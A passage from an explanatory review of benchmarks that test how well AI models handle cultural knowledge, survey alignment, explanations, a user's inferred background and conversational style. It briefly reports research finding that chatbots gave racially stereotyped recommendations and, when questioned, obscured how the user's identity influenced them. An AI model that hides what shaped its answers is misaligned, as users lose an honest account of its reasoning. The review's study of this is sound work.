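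In this competition, an answer must exactly match a stored one after software has removed differences in details such as accents and word endings. The organisers chose this rule because similar answers can still be wrong. A croissant and a cake, for example, are different breakfasts. But the rule also marks correct answers wrong if they are worded unexpectedly. This may partly explain why GPT-4.1 did better on questions about France in French (78.6%) than in English (67.4%), where the stored answers are translations.

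### Scores of recent models

Newer models do very well on some cultural tests and badly on others. *Global PIQA* (2025) has multiple-choice questions about everyday physical common sense in 116 language varieties. Many of the questions involve local foods and customs. LLM Stats tracks the results on its *Global PIQA* leaderboard. *CulturalMenuBench* (2026) tests reasoning about food, and *CultureForest* (2026) sorts questions about cultural norms into easy, medium and hard. *MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers 11 language groups. Its questions, written from local sources, each have one short answer. Lin and colleagues' everyday scenarios also have short answers.

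| Test | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| *Global PIQA* | Gemini 3 Pro | 93.4% |
| *CulturalMenuBench* | GPT-5.5 | 81.4% (people: 86.9% on a sample) |
| *CultureForest*, easy / medium / hard | GPT-5.2 | 92.4% / 53.3% / 51.3% |
| Chen and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.9% |
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | 55.1% |
| Lin and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search | 44.5% |

Companies have released stronger models since, and these probably score higher. The spread in scores would be hard to interpret even with the latest models, because much of it comes from how the researchers chose their questions. Lin and colleagues removed every question that all 15 model set-ups answered correctly. They also had annotators make easy questions harder, for example by replacing Hong Kong with the name of a hiking trail there. Chen and colleagues flagged questions that models kept getting right, so that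 reviewers could revise, replace or reclassify them. These methods are good for telling strong models apart, but a model that scores 44% on such a test would not necessarily fail 56% of users.

Easy questions can hide differences in how well models reason. In *CultureForest*, nine models all scored between 91% and 96% on the easy questions. OpenAI's o3 scored lowest of the nine on those questions but highest on the hard ones.

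Unlike multiple-choice tests that accept only a letter, short-answer tests can also show how often a model doesn't commit to an answer. On Chen and colleagues' questions, Claude Opus 4.7 got 39.5% right and 21.7% wrong, and did not commit to an answer on 38.8%. GPT-5.5 got 55.1% right and 43.2% wrong. GPT-5.5 is well ahead if only right answers count, but subtracting wrong answers from right ones puts Claude ahead, by 17.8 points to 11.9. Someone asking what to wear to a funeral in an unfamiliar region might well prefer no definite answer to a wrong one.

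Gemini 3.1 Pro scores highest under both rules. It also marked the answers, but it only checked whether each reply contained the stored answer, which leaves limited room for favouritism.

### Whether a model can "align" with a country

Survey benchmarks have no right answers, so interpreting their scores depends even more on what a model's choice of option means. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) identified three assumptions behind claims that a model shares a culture's values.

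- Stability: the result stays much the same when only the presentation of the questions changes.
- Extrapolability: agreement with a culture on a few issues predicts agreement with it on others.
- Steerability: a prompt can reliably make a model answer as people from a particular culture would.

They tested these assumptions on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. To test stability, they took 180 survey questions with answers from 15 countries and varied whether the options ran from "very important" to "not at all important" or the reverse, and whether the model replied with a number or with the words of the option. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation between countries was 0.114, and the changes in presentation often shifted a model's answers by more than that.

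A second stability test looked for preferences that might show up when models rated cover letters for technology jobs, without being asked about values. It used the six dimensions on which the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede compared national cultures, such as individualism and acceptance of hierarchy. For each dimension, GPT-4o rewrote 100 letters in two contrasting tones, such as individualist and collectivist. The researchers then varied whether the model compared two letters or rated each alone, whether it had to give reasons first, whether the scale had four, five or six points, and whether the model played a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. These four changes across six dimensions gave 24 combinations, and the ratings shifted significantly (p < 0.01) in 13 of them.

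Some of these changes are substantive. A career coach and a hiring manager might reasonably want different things from a letter, and thinking before answering should change some answers. People's survey answers also depend on wording and scale, and Khan and colleagues did not measure how much theirs would shift on the same questions. Reversing the options gives better evidence because the question stays the same.

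To test extrapolability, the researchers used Hofstede's 24-question survey and data from 65 countries. Each model answered on behalf of 13 of the countries. The researchers then grouped the countries by similar scores, first using all six dimensions and then every possible subset. They compared the groupings with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement. The index was close to chance with only a few dimensions and rose above 0.8 with most of the six.

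The human data showed the same pattern, so this is not really a fault of the models. You can't infer much about a country's other values from how individualist it is, and a test on a handful of topics can't support a general claim about alignment with that country. The rise with more dimensions is also partly automatic, because a grouping based on five dimensions shares most of its data with one based on six. Only one model answered for each country, so some of the grouping in the model data may reflect which model answered.

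To test steerability, the researchers prompted the models to answer the 180 questions as people from each of the 15 countries would. With a prompt from earlier research, the average distance between a model's answers and a country's was 6.14 times the average distance between two countries. The ratio fell to 1.94 after software optimised the prompt using half of the questions. Even then, another country's answers would, on average, be a better guide to a country's opinions than those of a model prompted to answer as its people would.

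Part of this gap arises because a country's answer is an average over many people, while a model picks a single option. An individual from Japan would also be some way from the Japanese average. The ratio of 6.14 is also hard to reconcile with the standard deviation of 0.114, which implies that two countries typically differ by about 0.16 on a question. Six times that is almost 1, the full width of the scale, so the models would have had to choose the opposite extreme nearly every time. Random answers would come closer. The models probably did steer badly, but the ratio is weak evidence of how badly.

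In their last experiment, Khan and colleagues revisited a claim by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. Mazeika and colleagues had forced the model to choose between saving people in one country and saving people in another. Khan and colleagues compared 11 countries in pairs. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, GPT-4o again favoured some countries over others. When they added "no preference" as a fifth option, it chose that 100% of the time.

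They conclude that such preferences are largely a product of the format. The result doesn't quite support this, because a trained habit of saying "no preference" could hide a real bias. That bias might appear when someone asks the model to rank job applicants from different countries and it can't stay neutral. Which format is more informative depends on whether the tester cares about situations where the model can stay neutral or those where it has to choose.

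A claim that a model aligns with Jordan, for example, therefore needs more than one closeness score. The tester should repeat the survey with reversed options and different wording, and check that Jordan's lead over other countries is larger than the score changes these variations cause. Khan and colleagues also recommend that researchers commit to their methods before seeing results, and that others try to disprove the findings. They still see some value in survey evaluations, and accept that the three assumptions may hold in particular cases.

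The models tested in earlier work are now old, but *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, October 2026) found a related problem. It compared two ways of getting a group's opinions from a model. A tester can ask the model what percentage of the group would choose each option, or have it answer as a typical member and record the probability it gives each option. The two methods produced different most likely answers on 37% of World Values Survey questions, averaged over three open models. The stated percentages were closer to human opinion, so a model can score well at describing a group and still give different answers when it speaks as a member.

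Liu and colleagues also found that a model can score well by spreading its percentages fairly evenly over the options. When the prompt named no country, the percentages OLMo-3.1-32B stated matched Mongolia second best out of 66 countries and regions, although the model was trained on virtually no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers are spread almost evenly over the options, and models tend to state fairly even percentages too. In the earlier example of a country where 80% agree or strongly agree, a model that puts 25% on every option has a Wasserstein distance of 0.22, the same as a model that always answers "agree".

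### Judgements with explanations

A test can also ask a model to explain its answer. In *CURE*, Vo and Koyejo (2026) call a test of answers alone "thin" and a test of reasoning "thick". They borrow the terms from the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, who used "thick description" for accounts that include what behaviour means to the people involved. Ten models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, judged 1,000 situations from each of four datasets, including NormAd, once with only a label and once with an explanation of two to four sentences. Both versions described the situation, so the experiment shows the effect of having to explain but not the effect of a more realistic question.

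Vo and Koyejo's results only partly support their conclusion that label-only tests systematically overestimate cultural competence. On most of the datasets, models judged more situations correctly when they gave only a label, but on NormAd they did better when they had to explain. Explaining raised the average macro F1, which gives rare labels as much weight as common ones, from 0.67 to 0.74.

Macro F1 matters because the labels are unbalanced. In one dataset, "yes" is the right answer 65% of the time, so a model that always says yes would be 65% accurate but have a macro F1 of only 0.39. Plain accuracy may therefore partly reward models for giving the common answer, which they seem to do less when they have to explain their answers. By macro F1, the label-only test understated what the models could do.

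The quality of the explanations is better evidence for the claim. GPT-5 scored them from 0 to 1. On NormAd it checked how much of the relevant norm each explanation covered, and no model averaged more than 0.55. A model could correctly say that Michael's clean plate was unacceptable but then discuss only general table manners, without mentioning that leftover food signifies abundance. On a dataset about ethnic, religious and regional groups within countries, no model scored above 0.58 for attention to the group in question. Three people rated 400 of the responses, and their ratings had correlations of 0.72 to 0.81 with GPT-5's.

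A coverage score of 0.55 can't be compared directly with an accuracy of, say, 80%, and a four-sentence explanation may leave out things the model knows. But someone who asks for advice about a dinner needs the reason as well as the answer, because the same answer may not suit the next dinner.

### From answers to writing

Uzor and colleagues found a much larger gap between choosing an answer and explaining it. They wrote 296 questions from Igbo community sources, on subjects such as kinship, funerals and proverbs, and gave each to models both as multiple choice and as a request for a short explanation. A native-speaking linguist scored the explanations for 59 of them. On those questions, GPT-4o mini chose the right option 87.0% of the time but gave a fully correct explanation only 2.3% of the time. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the best of the eight models, the figures were 97.2% and 26.0%.

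The linguist scored language and cultural accuracy separately, each out of 2. Four models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B, averaged between 1.74 and 2.00 for language but about 0.1 or less for accuracy. Anyone judging them by their fluency would have greatly overestimated their cultural knowledge. For most of the models, accuracy was about as low in English as in Igbo, so translation was not the main problem.

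The multiple-choice questions may have been too easy. One is about a proverb on sharing first with the extended family and then within the nuclear family. A wrong option says that people must divide everything into equal portions "to promote absolute egalitarianism". A model can reject that without knowing any Igbo proverbs, and with English prompts two models scored 99% or more. A single linguist marked all the explanations, so nobody knows how strict the marking was. A more generous marker might have narrowed the gap, but could have closed it only by marking most of the answers differently. The models are also small or old by the standards of late 2026.

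In *TALES*, Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) studied longer texts and could check whether a model had learned the facts it got wrong. Six models wrote 540 stories set in 71 places in India, in English and 13 Indian languages. The researchers recruited 108 people from those places to mark anything that misrepresented their culture. In one story, an Odia wedding feast included pakhala, a fermented rice dish that Odia people do not usually serve at weddings. The annotators marked 2,925 passages and found at least one problem in 88% of the stories.

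The researchers then turned the marked passages into 1,683 questions, such as which of three Odia dishes is typically absent from wedding feasts. GPT-4.1 drafted the questions, and people checked them. On average, the models correctly answered 77% of the English questions and 60% of those in Indian languages.

| Model | All English questions | English questions from its own errors | Average story rating (1 to 5) |
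|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 32B | 69.4% | 72.2% | 2.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 72.2% | 71.2% | 2.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 72.0% | 74.1% | 3.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.4% | 75.7% | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.2% | 86.7% | 3.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.3% | 78.0% | 4.1 |

The most informative percentages are in the middle column, which shows that each model could correctly answer roughly three-quarters or more of the questions based on mistakes in its own English stories. Bhagat and colleagues infer that most of the errors come from failing to apply knowledge rather than lacking it. This is plausible because a quiz question singles out the relevant fact, while a model describing a feast first has to identify pakhala as a detail to check.

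The gap may be smaller than it looks. Annotators marked spelling mistakes, clichés and gaps in logic as well as passages about cultural facts. Some quiz questions only ask which of two sentences is a cliché. When two reviewers checked the same question, they agreed only 68.5% of the time on whether it had a single answer. Multiple-choice and true/false items, where guessing helps, make up 43% of the English questions and 28% of the others, which could also explain some of the drop between English and Indian languages.

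Although 88% of the stories contained a mistake, the models handled most culturally specific items, such as dishes, clothes and rituals, correctly. They got 4.5% to 11.4% of these items wrong, depending on the model. Each story contains about 69 such items, so even a model with a 3% error rate would make a mistake in 88% of its stories if errors were independent. These mistakes still matter because one absurd detail can spoil a whole story for the reader.

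Counting errors alone would also reward bland writing. Llama 3.3 70B had the fewest problems per story (3.5), partly because it included the fewest cultural details. Gemini 2.5 Pro had slightly more problems (3.9) but included almost twice as many details, and people found its stories much easier to relate to.

### What a low score still shows

Defenders of knowledge tests can still argue that a low score reveals a real defect. The TALES quiz shows how scores can help diagnose a model's errors. In Indian languages, Aya 32B correctly answered only 36.5% of the questions based on its own errors, so lack of knowledge is a good explanation for many of those errors, and better training data would probably help. In English, Llama 3.3 70B correctly answered 86.7% of the questions based on its own errors, so teaching it more facts would probably change little.

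The reply is sound unless the low score comes from blank answers, strict matching or a cautious model. It also applies more to whole products than to models on their own, because many products can look things up. On Lin and colleagues' questions, web search raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 37.9% to 44.5%. Chen and colleagues found that retrieved documents gave only limited and uneven help with obscure cultural facts. So to handle a request that depends on a local fact, a system probably needs to have the fact or be able to find it, but the Igbo and Indian results suggest that this is not enough.

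Nobody seems to have published a correlation between static cultural scores and how well models serve real users. The closest evidence is from TALES, where accuracy on the English questions correlates with the average story rating at about 0.85 across the six models. This is encouraging for knowledge tests, but the correlation falls to about 0.69 without Gemini 2.5 Pro, and five or six models are very few. The questions also came from errors in the same stories, and the raters were paid annotators who had just been looking for mistakes in stories they had not asked for.

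## How a model works out a user's background, and whether it uses it

The person in Egypt who asked what a wedding costs gave the model only a sentence in English to work from. Most cultural tests name the country, so the model only has to recall what it knows about the place. When the country isn't named, the model also has to infer where the user comes from and adapt its reply to that inference.

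According to *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026), deployed models often receive the user's location through the system prompt, the instructions a company places before the conversation. Tests leave this cue out. A location would probably have corrected the wedding answer, but it would help less with a Korean student in Toronto who wants to write to a professor in Seoul.

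### Inferring and adapting

Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, combine inferring and adapting in one formula:

P(y | X) = Σ P(y | X, B) P(B | X)

X is the conversation so far, y is a possible reply, and B is a possible background for the user. P(B | X) is the probability the model assigns to a background after reading the conversation. P(y | X, B) is the probability that the model would give the reply y to a user with that background. The sum runs over all the backgrounds the user might have.

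Suppose a user mentions buying a thermometer at Fnac, a French retail chain, and asks what temperature it shows. For simplicity, assume the user is either French or American. These invented figures describe three models that might answer.

| | Probability that the user is French | Chance of Celsius for a French user | Chance of Celsius for an American user | Overall chance of Celsius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
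| Infers and adapts | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.865 |
| Misses the cue | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.355 |
| Infers but fails to adapt | 0.98 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.355 |

For the model that infers and adapts, the calculation is 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.865. The other two models answer in Celsius equally often, so a test based only on replies can't distinguish them. But one needs to get better at detecting cues, while the other already detects the cue and needs to use it in its reply.

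Miao and colleagues built CAPRI, a dataset of 4,992 short English conversations, to separate these failures. Each conversation ends in a question about a picture, such as the temperature on a thermometer or the price of a chair. The researchers gave each conversation to a model twice, once to answer the question and once to name the user's country. The ten countries are Brazil, China, France, India, Iran, Israel, Japan, South Korea, the UK and the US. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote conversations with two empty slots and filled them with cues for each country, so the same conversation exists in up to ten national versions, each at six levels.

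| Level | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| No history | Only the final question |
| Neutral | A conversation with vague phrases in the slots, such as "an online platform" |
| One cue | A conversation that stops after the first cue, such as Fnac |
| Two cues | A conversation that stops after the second cue, such as a French phone number |
| Full | The whole conversation, with both cues |
| Explicit | The neutral conversation plus "I am from France" |

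These results are for the best model in each of four families (Llama 3.2, Qwen3-VL, Gemma 4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite). With the neutral conversation, models almost never named the right country because they had nothing to base it on. Their accuracy rose to about 80% with one cue and was almost perfect with two. Their use of the right unit started at 30–60%, rose much more slowly, and still lagged behind when the conversation contained both cues. The explicit label narrowed the gap between naming the country and using its unit for every family except Llama 3.2.

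The gap between the two accuracy figures is hard to interpret because their baselines are different. Apart from prices, most of the unit questions are a choice between metric and imperial, and most of the ten countries use metric. A program that ignored the conversation and always answered in metric units and US dollars would get about 74% of the units right, so a model that scored 70% would be doing worse than that program. Prices are a better test because each country has its own currency.

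The prompt made the task easier than real use by telling models to suit the answer to the user's "preference and cultural background", which users don't normally do, yet models still fell short. It also made the task harder by requiring one number and one unit. That ruled out "40 °C (104 °F)", which is probably the best reply when a model is unsure where someone is from.

People who played the chatbot used an expected unit in 91.2% of the conversations, so the cues were clear enough for a person to follow. Several gave room sizes in jō or pyeong, traditional Japanese and Korean units. No model used these units, and the answer key doesn't include them.

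### What helps models use what they infer

The gap shrank when models wrote out their reasoning before answering, and shrank much further when the prompt told them to work out the user's background and answer accordingly. They then used the right unit at least as often as they named the right country. Unit accuracy can be higher because a model that mistakes a Brazilian user for a Portuguese one will still choose Celsius. So the models had the knowledge they needed but did not combine it unprompted. This is much like the models in TALES that put pakhala on the menu of an Odia wedding.

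Larger models were also more likely to link the user's background explicitly to the choice of unit. Miao and colleagues used software to find reasoning that made this link with a word such as "so" or "therefore". With the step-by-step instructions, the share of reasoning in which the software found the link rose from 71% in the smaller Qwen3-VL model to 97% in the larger one, and from 3% to 37% to 93% across three sizes of Gemma 4. The software missed some links. When the researchers read ten Qwen answers that it had placed one level lower, nine made the connection without using any of the words it searched for.

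Miao and colleagues conclude that small models have an "intrinsic limitation" that guidance can't overcome, but the trend favors larger models. The only closed model they tested, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, is a light version designed for quick replies. The strongest models of late 2026 are more capable and often reason before they answer, so the gap is probably smaller in those models, at least for units.

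The results without any conversation suggest that the formula describes what a good reply requires rather than what these models compute. When asked to name the user's country with nothing to go on, models most often declined. When they did name one, it was usually the US, which the larger Qwen model chose 94% of the time. Yet their answers were mostly in metric units. A model that averaged over backgrounds and gave the US almost all the probability would have answered in Fahrenheit. Prices were the exception, and Gemini quoted them in dollars every time.

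CAPRI also has questions with no right answer, such as whether a clock shows afternoon or evening, or whether a basket holds "some" eggs or is "half" full. For these questions, the researchers measured how often a model's answers differed between two countries. Answers generally differed more often as implicit cues accumulated, but a change doesn't necessarily mean the model adapted to the user's country. In one set of ten clock pictures, a single cue from any of nine of the ten countries changed Gemini's answer from "evening" to "night".

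An explicit label and an implicit cue can also have different effects. Gemini described the eggs in one picture as "some" by default, and as "half" for a user called Lucas who mentioned samba. When the user said "I am from Brazil" instead, Gemini again answered "some". Across all such questions, implicit Brazilian cues changed 14 of 132 answers and the explicit label changed 8. That difference could easily be chance, but it still isn't safe to assume that a model will respond to implicit cues as it does to an explicit label.

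### Norms that a person may follow or reject

Once the user's country is known, choosing a unit takes little more than a lookup. Health advice is harder because people from the same country follow different norms. *CCBENCH* (Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes each user by the norms that person follows or rejects.

The norms come from health profiles by Mosaica, a resource on different cultures that experts compile from interviews and work with communities. One Afghan norm is that a person may hesitate to ask questions out of deference. The researchers linked each norm to one or more values, such as respect for authority and a wish for politeness and harmony for this one. They then created 60 personas, ten for each of six cultures (Afghan, Burmese, Chinese, Māori, Nepali and Vietnamese), and gave each a random set of values. A persona with both of the values behind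 a norm follows it, and a persona with neither rejects it. If a persona holds only one, the norm counts as neutral and isn't scored.

GPT-5.2 wrote 18 earlier conversations between each persona and an AI assistant. Fifteen started from opening messages in WildChat and three from questions about health or everyday life. The personas never name their culture, but they might say "Namaste" or mention that they eat halal food. The model being tested reads these conversations and then answers one of 52 questions taken from online health forums. There are 3,120 combinations of persona and question.

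For each norm that a persona follows or rejects, GPT-5.2 also wrote a recommendation for the reply. An example in the instructions to the judge is to move medicine to after sunset for someone who fasts during Ramadan. GPT-5.2 then checked whether the reply met each recommendation. The follow rate F is the share of recommendations met for norms that the persona follows, and the avoid rate A is the share met for norms that the persona rejects. The overall score is their harmonic mean:

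score = 2FA / (F + A)

Given the earlier conversations, GPT-5.2 had a follow rate of 0.065 and an avoid rate of 0.517. Its score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.065 × 0.517 / 0.582, or 0.115, while their ordinary average would be 0.291. A harmonic mean stays close to the smaller number, so a model can't score well by treating everyone alike. GPT-5.2's score therefore depends almost entirely on its follow rate, and even a perfect avoid rate would have raised it only to 0.122.

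The table gives each rate in three conditions: with the question alone, with the earlier conversations, and with a plain statement of the persona's norms. The model names follow the paper's results table, which lists DeepSeek R1 where the paper's description of the experiment lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Model | Follow rate: alone / conversations / norms stated | Avoid rate: alone / conversations / norms stated | Score: conversations / norms stated |
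|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.035 / 0.065 / 0.222 | 0.473 / 0.517 / 0.509 | 0.115 / 0.309 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.021 / 0.049 / 0.267 | 0.382 / 0.453 / 0.394 | 0.088 / 0.318 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.023 / 0.044 / 0.237 | 0.382 / 0.460 / 0.277 | 0.080 / 0.255 |
| Llama 90B | 0.018 / 0.026 / 0.145 | 0.397 / 0.379 / 0.255 | 0.049 / 0.185 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 0.014 / 0.062 / 0.009 | 0.286 / 0.437 / 0.009 | 0.109 / 0.009 |

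Qwen often returned no answer at all when the prompt contained extra context, so its figures with the norms stated mean little.

Varadarajan and colleagues call the avoid rate "stereotype resistance", which is too generous. GPT-5.2 had an avoid rate of 0.473 with no information about the user, and after 18 conversations the rate had risen by less than 0.05. A standard reply about a headache doesn't mention family elders or herbal remedies, so it suits a persona who rejects those norms even if the model has noticed nothing about them. The researchers themselves say that models appear to resist stereotypes mainly because their default replies contain few cultural markers.

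They call this a "Western default". That may be right, but the benchmark has no Western personas, so it can't show whether the default replies would suit Western users any better.

The follow rates are more worrying. Personas reveal some of the norms only in how they talk, but they directly state practices such as deferring to elders. A model doesn't need to guess the user's culture to follow a stated practice, so when it ignores one, it has failed to use something the user told it. The conversations helped a little. GPT-5.2 scored 0.115 with them. The paper reports 0.036 without them, but the rates in the table imply 0.065, which would make the improvement smaller.

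Asking models to look for cultural cues step by step raised the score to 0.172 for both GPT-5.2 and Gemini. The effect was modest compared with CAPRI, where similar instructions more or less closed the gap. The likely reason is that a model can choose the right unit once it has identified a user as French, but identifying that a user defers to elders doesn't settle how to advise them about a rash.

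### Why scores stay low when the norms are stated

Even with the norms in the prompt, no model scored above 0.318. The scores must be low partly because the models fail to adapt, but the checklist probably lowers them too.

One problem is that the checklist has a recommendation for every norm a persona follows or rejects, and the average Chinese persona has almost 16. A doctor who answered a question about sleep by addressing the three norms that mattered most would meet about a fifth of the recommendations. GPT-5.2 chose questions that it judged relevant to more than 90% of the norms, but one health question seems unlikely to be relevant to organ donation, warm food and unlucky appointment dates at once.

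The judge's instructions are also strict. It must count partial alignment as a failure and lean towards "false" when a reply is vague or generic. The judge is a language model that agreed only moderately with people, so the figures are not reliable to the three decimal places reported.

It is not obvious that good advice should accommodate some of the norms, such as that a person may stop taking prescribed medicine when the symptoms go away, or a diet high in sugar and low in water. GPT-5.2's wording of the recommendation determines whether a reply should go along with these norms or gently argue against them, and the score treats them like any other norm.

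Stating the norms also lowered every model's avoid rate from its level with the conversations alone. DeepSeek R1's rate fell from 0.460 to 0.277. Perhaps models that read a list of norms start to accommodate them even when the list says the persona rejects them. If so, adding cultural information to a prompt could make replies worse for people who don't fit the usual description of their culture.

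### Language as a cue

The language a user writes in can suggest their country even when they reveal nothing else about themselves. In a small extension of CAPRI, Miao and colleagues translated conversations about prices into French, Korean and Portuguese. The larger Qwen model easily named the expected country, even from the final question alone. Yet it gave 29% of those prices in dollars, compared with 5% when the conversation also contained both cues. The expected country for French was France, although a user in Senegal might have written the same words.

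*Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar bias towards the US in a much larger test. It gave 32 models 2,156 questions in 12 languages about things that vary from place to place, such as laws, dates and measurements, without naming the place. The models favoured answers that apply in the US, even when the question was in a language other than English. The bias was stronger after instruction tuning, the additional training that teaches a model to follow requests.

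Language can also change advice that has no obvious connection with a country. In *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, Jain and Chopra (2026) used WildChat to derive 20 requests for advice on matters such as sleep, investing and job interviews. They put these to five small and medium-sized models, including Qwen3-14B and Aya 32B, in English, Chinese, Hindi, Hebrew, Swahili and Brazilian Portuguese. An AI judge gave lower marks to the replies in Hindi, Hebrew and Swahili. The judge doesn't seem to have been biased against the languages themselves, because English replies translated into Hindi scored higher than Hindi replies translated into English.

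Jain and Chopra then translated all the replies into English and had the judge assign each to one of six cultures. The judge matched most of them to the culture associated with the original language. They infer that models draw on different cultural context in each language, but they had instructed the judge to consider idioms and linguistic patterns, which can survive translation. The judge also had no option for a reply that reflects no particular culture.

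The requests were also not quite as neutral as the researchers intended. One is about a house that costs "75lacks", a misspelling of lakhs, which is the same kind of implicit cue that appeared in Khona's Indian prompts.

Their other test avoids most of these problems. They translated more than 750 CulturalBench questions and gave them to Qwen3-14B. Its accuracy varied much more across languages than it did when they added random strings of characters to the questions. So language affects which cultural facts this model gets right, though the model is small.

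Much stronger models vary in tone from one language to another. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, analysed a sample of 309,815 conversations in 20 languages with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Claude labelled which of 339 values, such as encouragement or accuracy, were present in each conversation, and the researchers compressed the labels into four scales. They adjusted for the task, the topic and the values that users expressed. The largest difference between languages was on a scale from warmth to rigour. Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic, where it joked more and affirmed people's ideas, and most rigorous in English and Russian, where it was more likely to challenge assumptions and ask for evidence.

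Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and come away with different impressions of how good it is. The company doesn't know what causes the differences or how much of the variation is desirable. A Hindi speaker might expect encouragement from an adviser, but encouragement would serve someone badly if they were about to put their savings into a bad plan.

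The four scales capture only 15% of the variation in Claude's values. The Decoder, a technology news site, adds that Sonnet 4.6, one of the models under study, assigned the labels, and that Anthropic could not fully rule out that language affected the labelling.

A model can answer differently in different languages without adapting to the user's culture. *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity* (Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli, 2026) compared one model's moral judgements in several languages with survey answers from the corresponding countries. The judgements changed with the language, but they did not reflect the moral differences between the countries.

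Language is also a poor cue to background for people who switch to English when they use AI, as many of Cohere's respondents did. An Indian engineer who does this may get the more rigorous answers Claude gives in English, with prices in dollars.

### Whether a model should guess

The tests so far treat a failure to adapt to the user as an error, but an old worry about personalisation is that adapting can also be wrong. Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024), in *Stereotype or Personalization?*, found that several popular chatbots gave racially stereotypical recommendations to users from four American racial groups, whether users stated their identity on purpose or revealed it by accident. When users asked about this, the replies obscured the influence of their identity. The researchers argue that a chatbot should say when a user's identity has affected its recommendations.

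The models are old, but the objection applies to better ones too, because a model could infer a user's country perfectly and still be wrong about the person. Suppose a model is 95% sure that a user comes from a country where 60% of people follow a certain dietary rule. The chance that the user comes from there and follows the rule is then 57%. Miao and colleagues chose units of measurement partly for this reason. People in France are unlikely to be offended by a temperature in Celsius, but a user who mentions Fnac, a French retailer, might be offended if the model adds a wine recommendation to their recipe.

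A model that declines to guess a user's background can still serve that user badly. It has to quote a price in some currency and describe some country's law, and the results of Mor-Lan and colleagues suggest that both will often be American. For a user in Egypt, this has the same effect as a wrong guess about their background.

Models could ask users about their background, but they rarely do. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models can recognise ambiguous questions when asked to judge them, but seldom ask for clarification when answering them. They were even less likely to ask when given retrieved documents. As in the CAPRI result, the model detects something relevant but does not act on it. *Knowing but Not Showing* recommends training that rewards clarifying questions and admissions of uncertainty as well as accurate answers.

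A clarifying question works best when it is about the task. "Which country is the wedding in?" is less intrusive than "What is your cultural background?" and more useful, since an Egyptian may be planning a wedding in London. Few people would want to answer questions about themselves when they have only asked what temperature a thermometer shows.

Another option is to revise the guess as the conversation goes on. The system in *Don't Box Me In* (Dai, Shen and colleagues, 2026) does this with country profiles based on Hofstede's six dimensions. After each message, it multiplies each profile's prior probability by how well the message fits that profile, then rescales the results to add up to 1. It then averages the profiles, using these probabilities as weights.

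Suppose that two profiles score 90 and 30 on individualism and start out equally likely, and that a new message fits the less individualist profile three times as well. The weights become 0.25 and 0.75, and the weighted average is 45. A system that kept only its best guess would use 30. The system described here then blends the average with an estimate of the user's style drawn directly from the conversation.

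On a test of recognising emotions in seven languages, this approach beat a version that used only the most likely profile by 0.5 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model and the type of question. It also did better in role-played social situations with a simulated partner. But the single-profile version lacked both the mixture of countries and the direct estimate of the person's style, so the improvement may have come mostly from the estimate of style.

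It also seems odd to avoid stereotypes by averaging them. In an example from Dai and colleagues, a speaker who stresses individual consequences gets a profile weighted towards the United States, though people everywhere talk like that when they negotiate. The researchers acknowledge that Hofstede's data describe whole countries and miss smaller groups within them. Neither of their tests shows whether real users would feel less stereotyped.

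Keeping the guess about a user's background open makes most sense for matters of degree, such as how direct or formal a reply should be, because the model can compromise and the user's next message may show whether that worked. It is much less useful for facts. An average of Egyptian and American wedding costs would be wrong in both countries, so a model that can't tell where the user is should ask, or give both figures and label each one.

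## Testing conversational style across situations and relationships

How direct or formal a reply should be is a matter of degree, so a test of linguistic style can't use the kind of answer key that works for questions about wedding costs. Havaldar and colleagues designed their Culturally-Aware Conversations benchmark to meet three requirements of their own: conversational framing, stylistic sensitivity and subjective correctness (accepting a range of replies).

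In one model of conversation, the right style depends on the situation, the speakers' relationship and their cultural background. People in one country may soften criticism of a boss but speak bluntly to a spouse, so a single directness score for that country would miss such differences. Linguists have long held similar views. As Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel explain in *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (2025), requests, refusals and criticism can threaten a person's "face", or public self-image, and speakers soften them in ways that vary between cultures. For example, an American may hear agreement in a Japanese colleague's "maybe" when it is meant as a polite refusal.

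### Forty-eight conversations

Four professors who had studied culture for more than a decade helped Havaldar and colleagues choose six situations in which good behaviour varies between cultures. Each situation has its own style scale.

| Scale | Example | Replies at the two ends |
|---|---|---|
| Directness to indirectness | A neighbour reports storm damage to a shared roof | States the damage / has heard the roof "might be affected" |
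| Politeness to rudeness | A boss comments on an employee's slides | Suggests clearer visuals, "if possible" / calls the slides "horribly text-cluttered" |
| Insistence to yielding | A grandparent offers a child some pie | "You must take a slice" / "You may have a slice" |
| Gratitude to expectation | Someone asks a friend to pick up groceries | "I would really appreciate it" / "You need to" |
| Pride to shame | A parent recalls a career setback | "Conquered" it / "suffered" it |
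| Self-disclosure to secrecy | A husband talks about stress at work | "Really scared about our future" / "nothing serious going on" |

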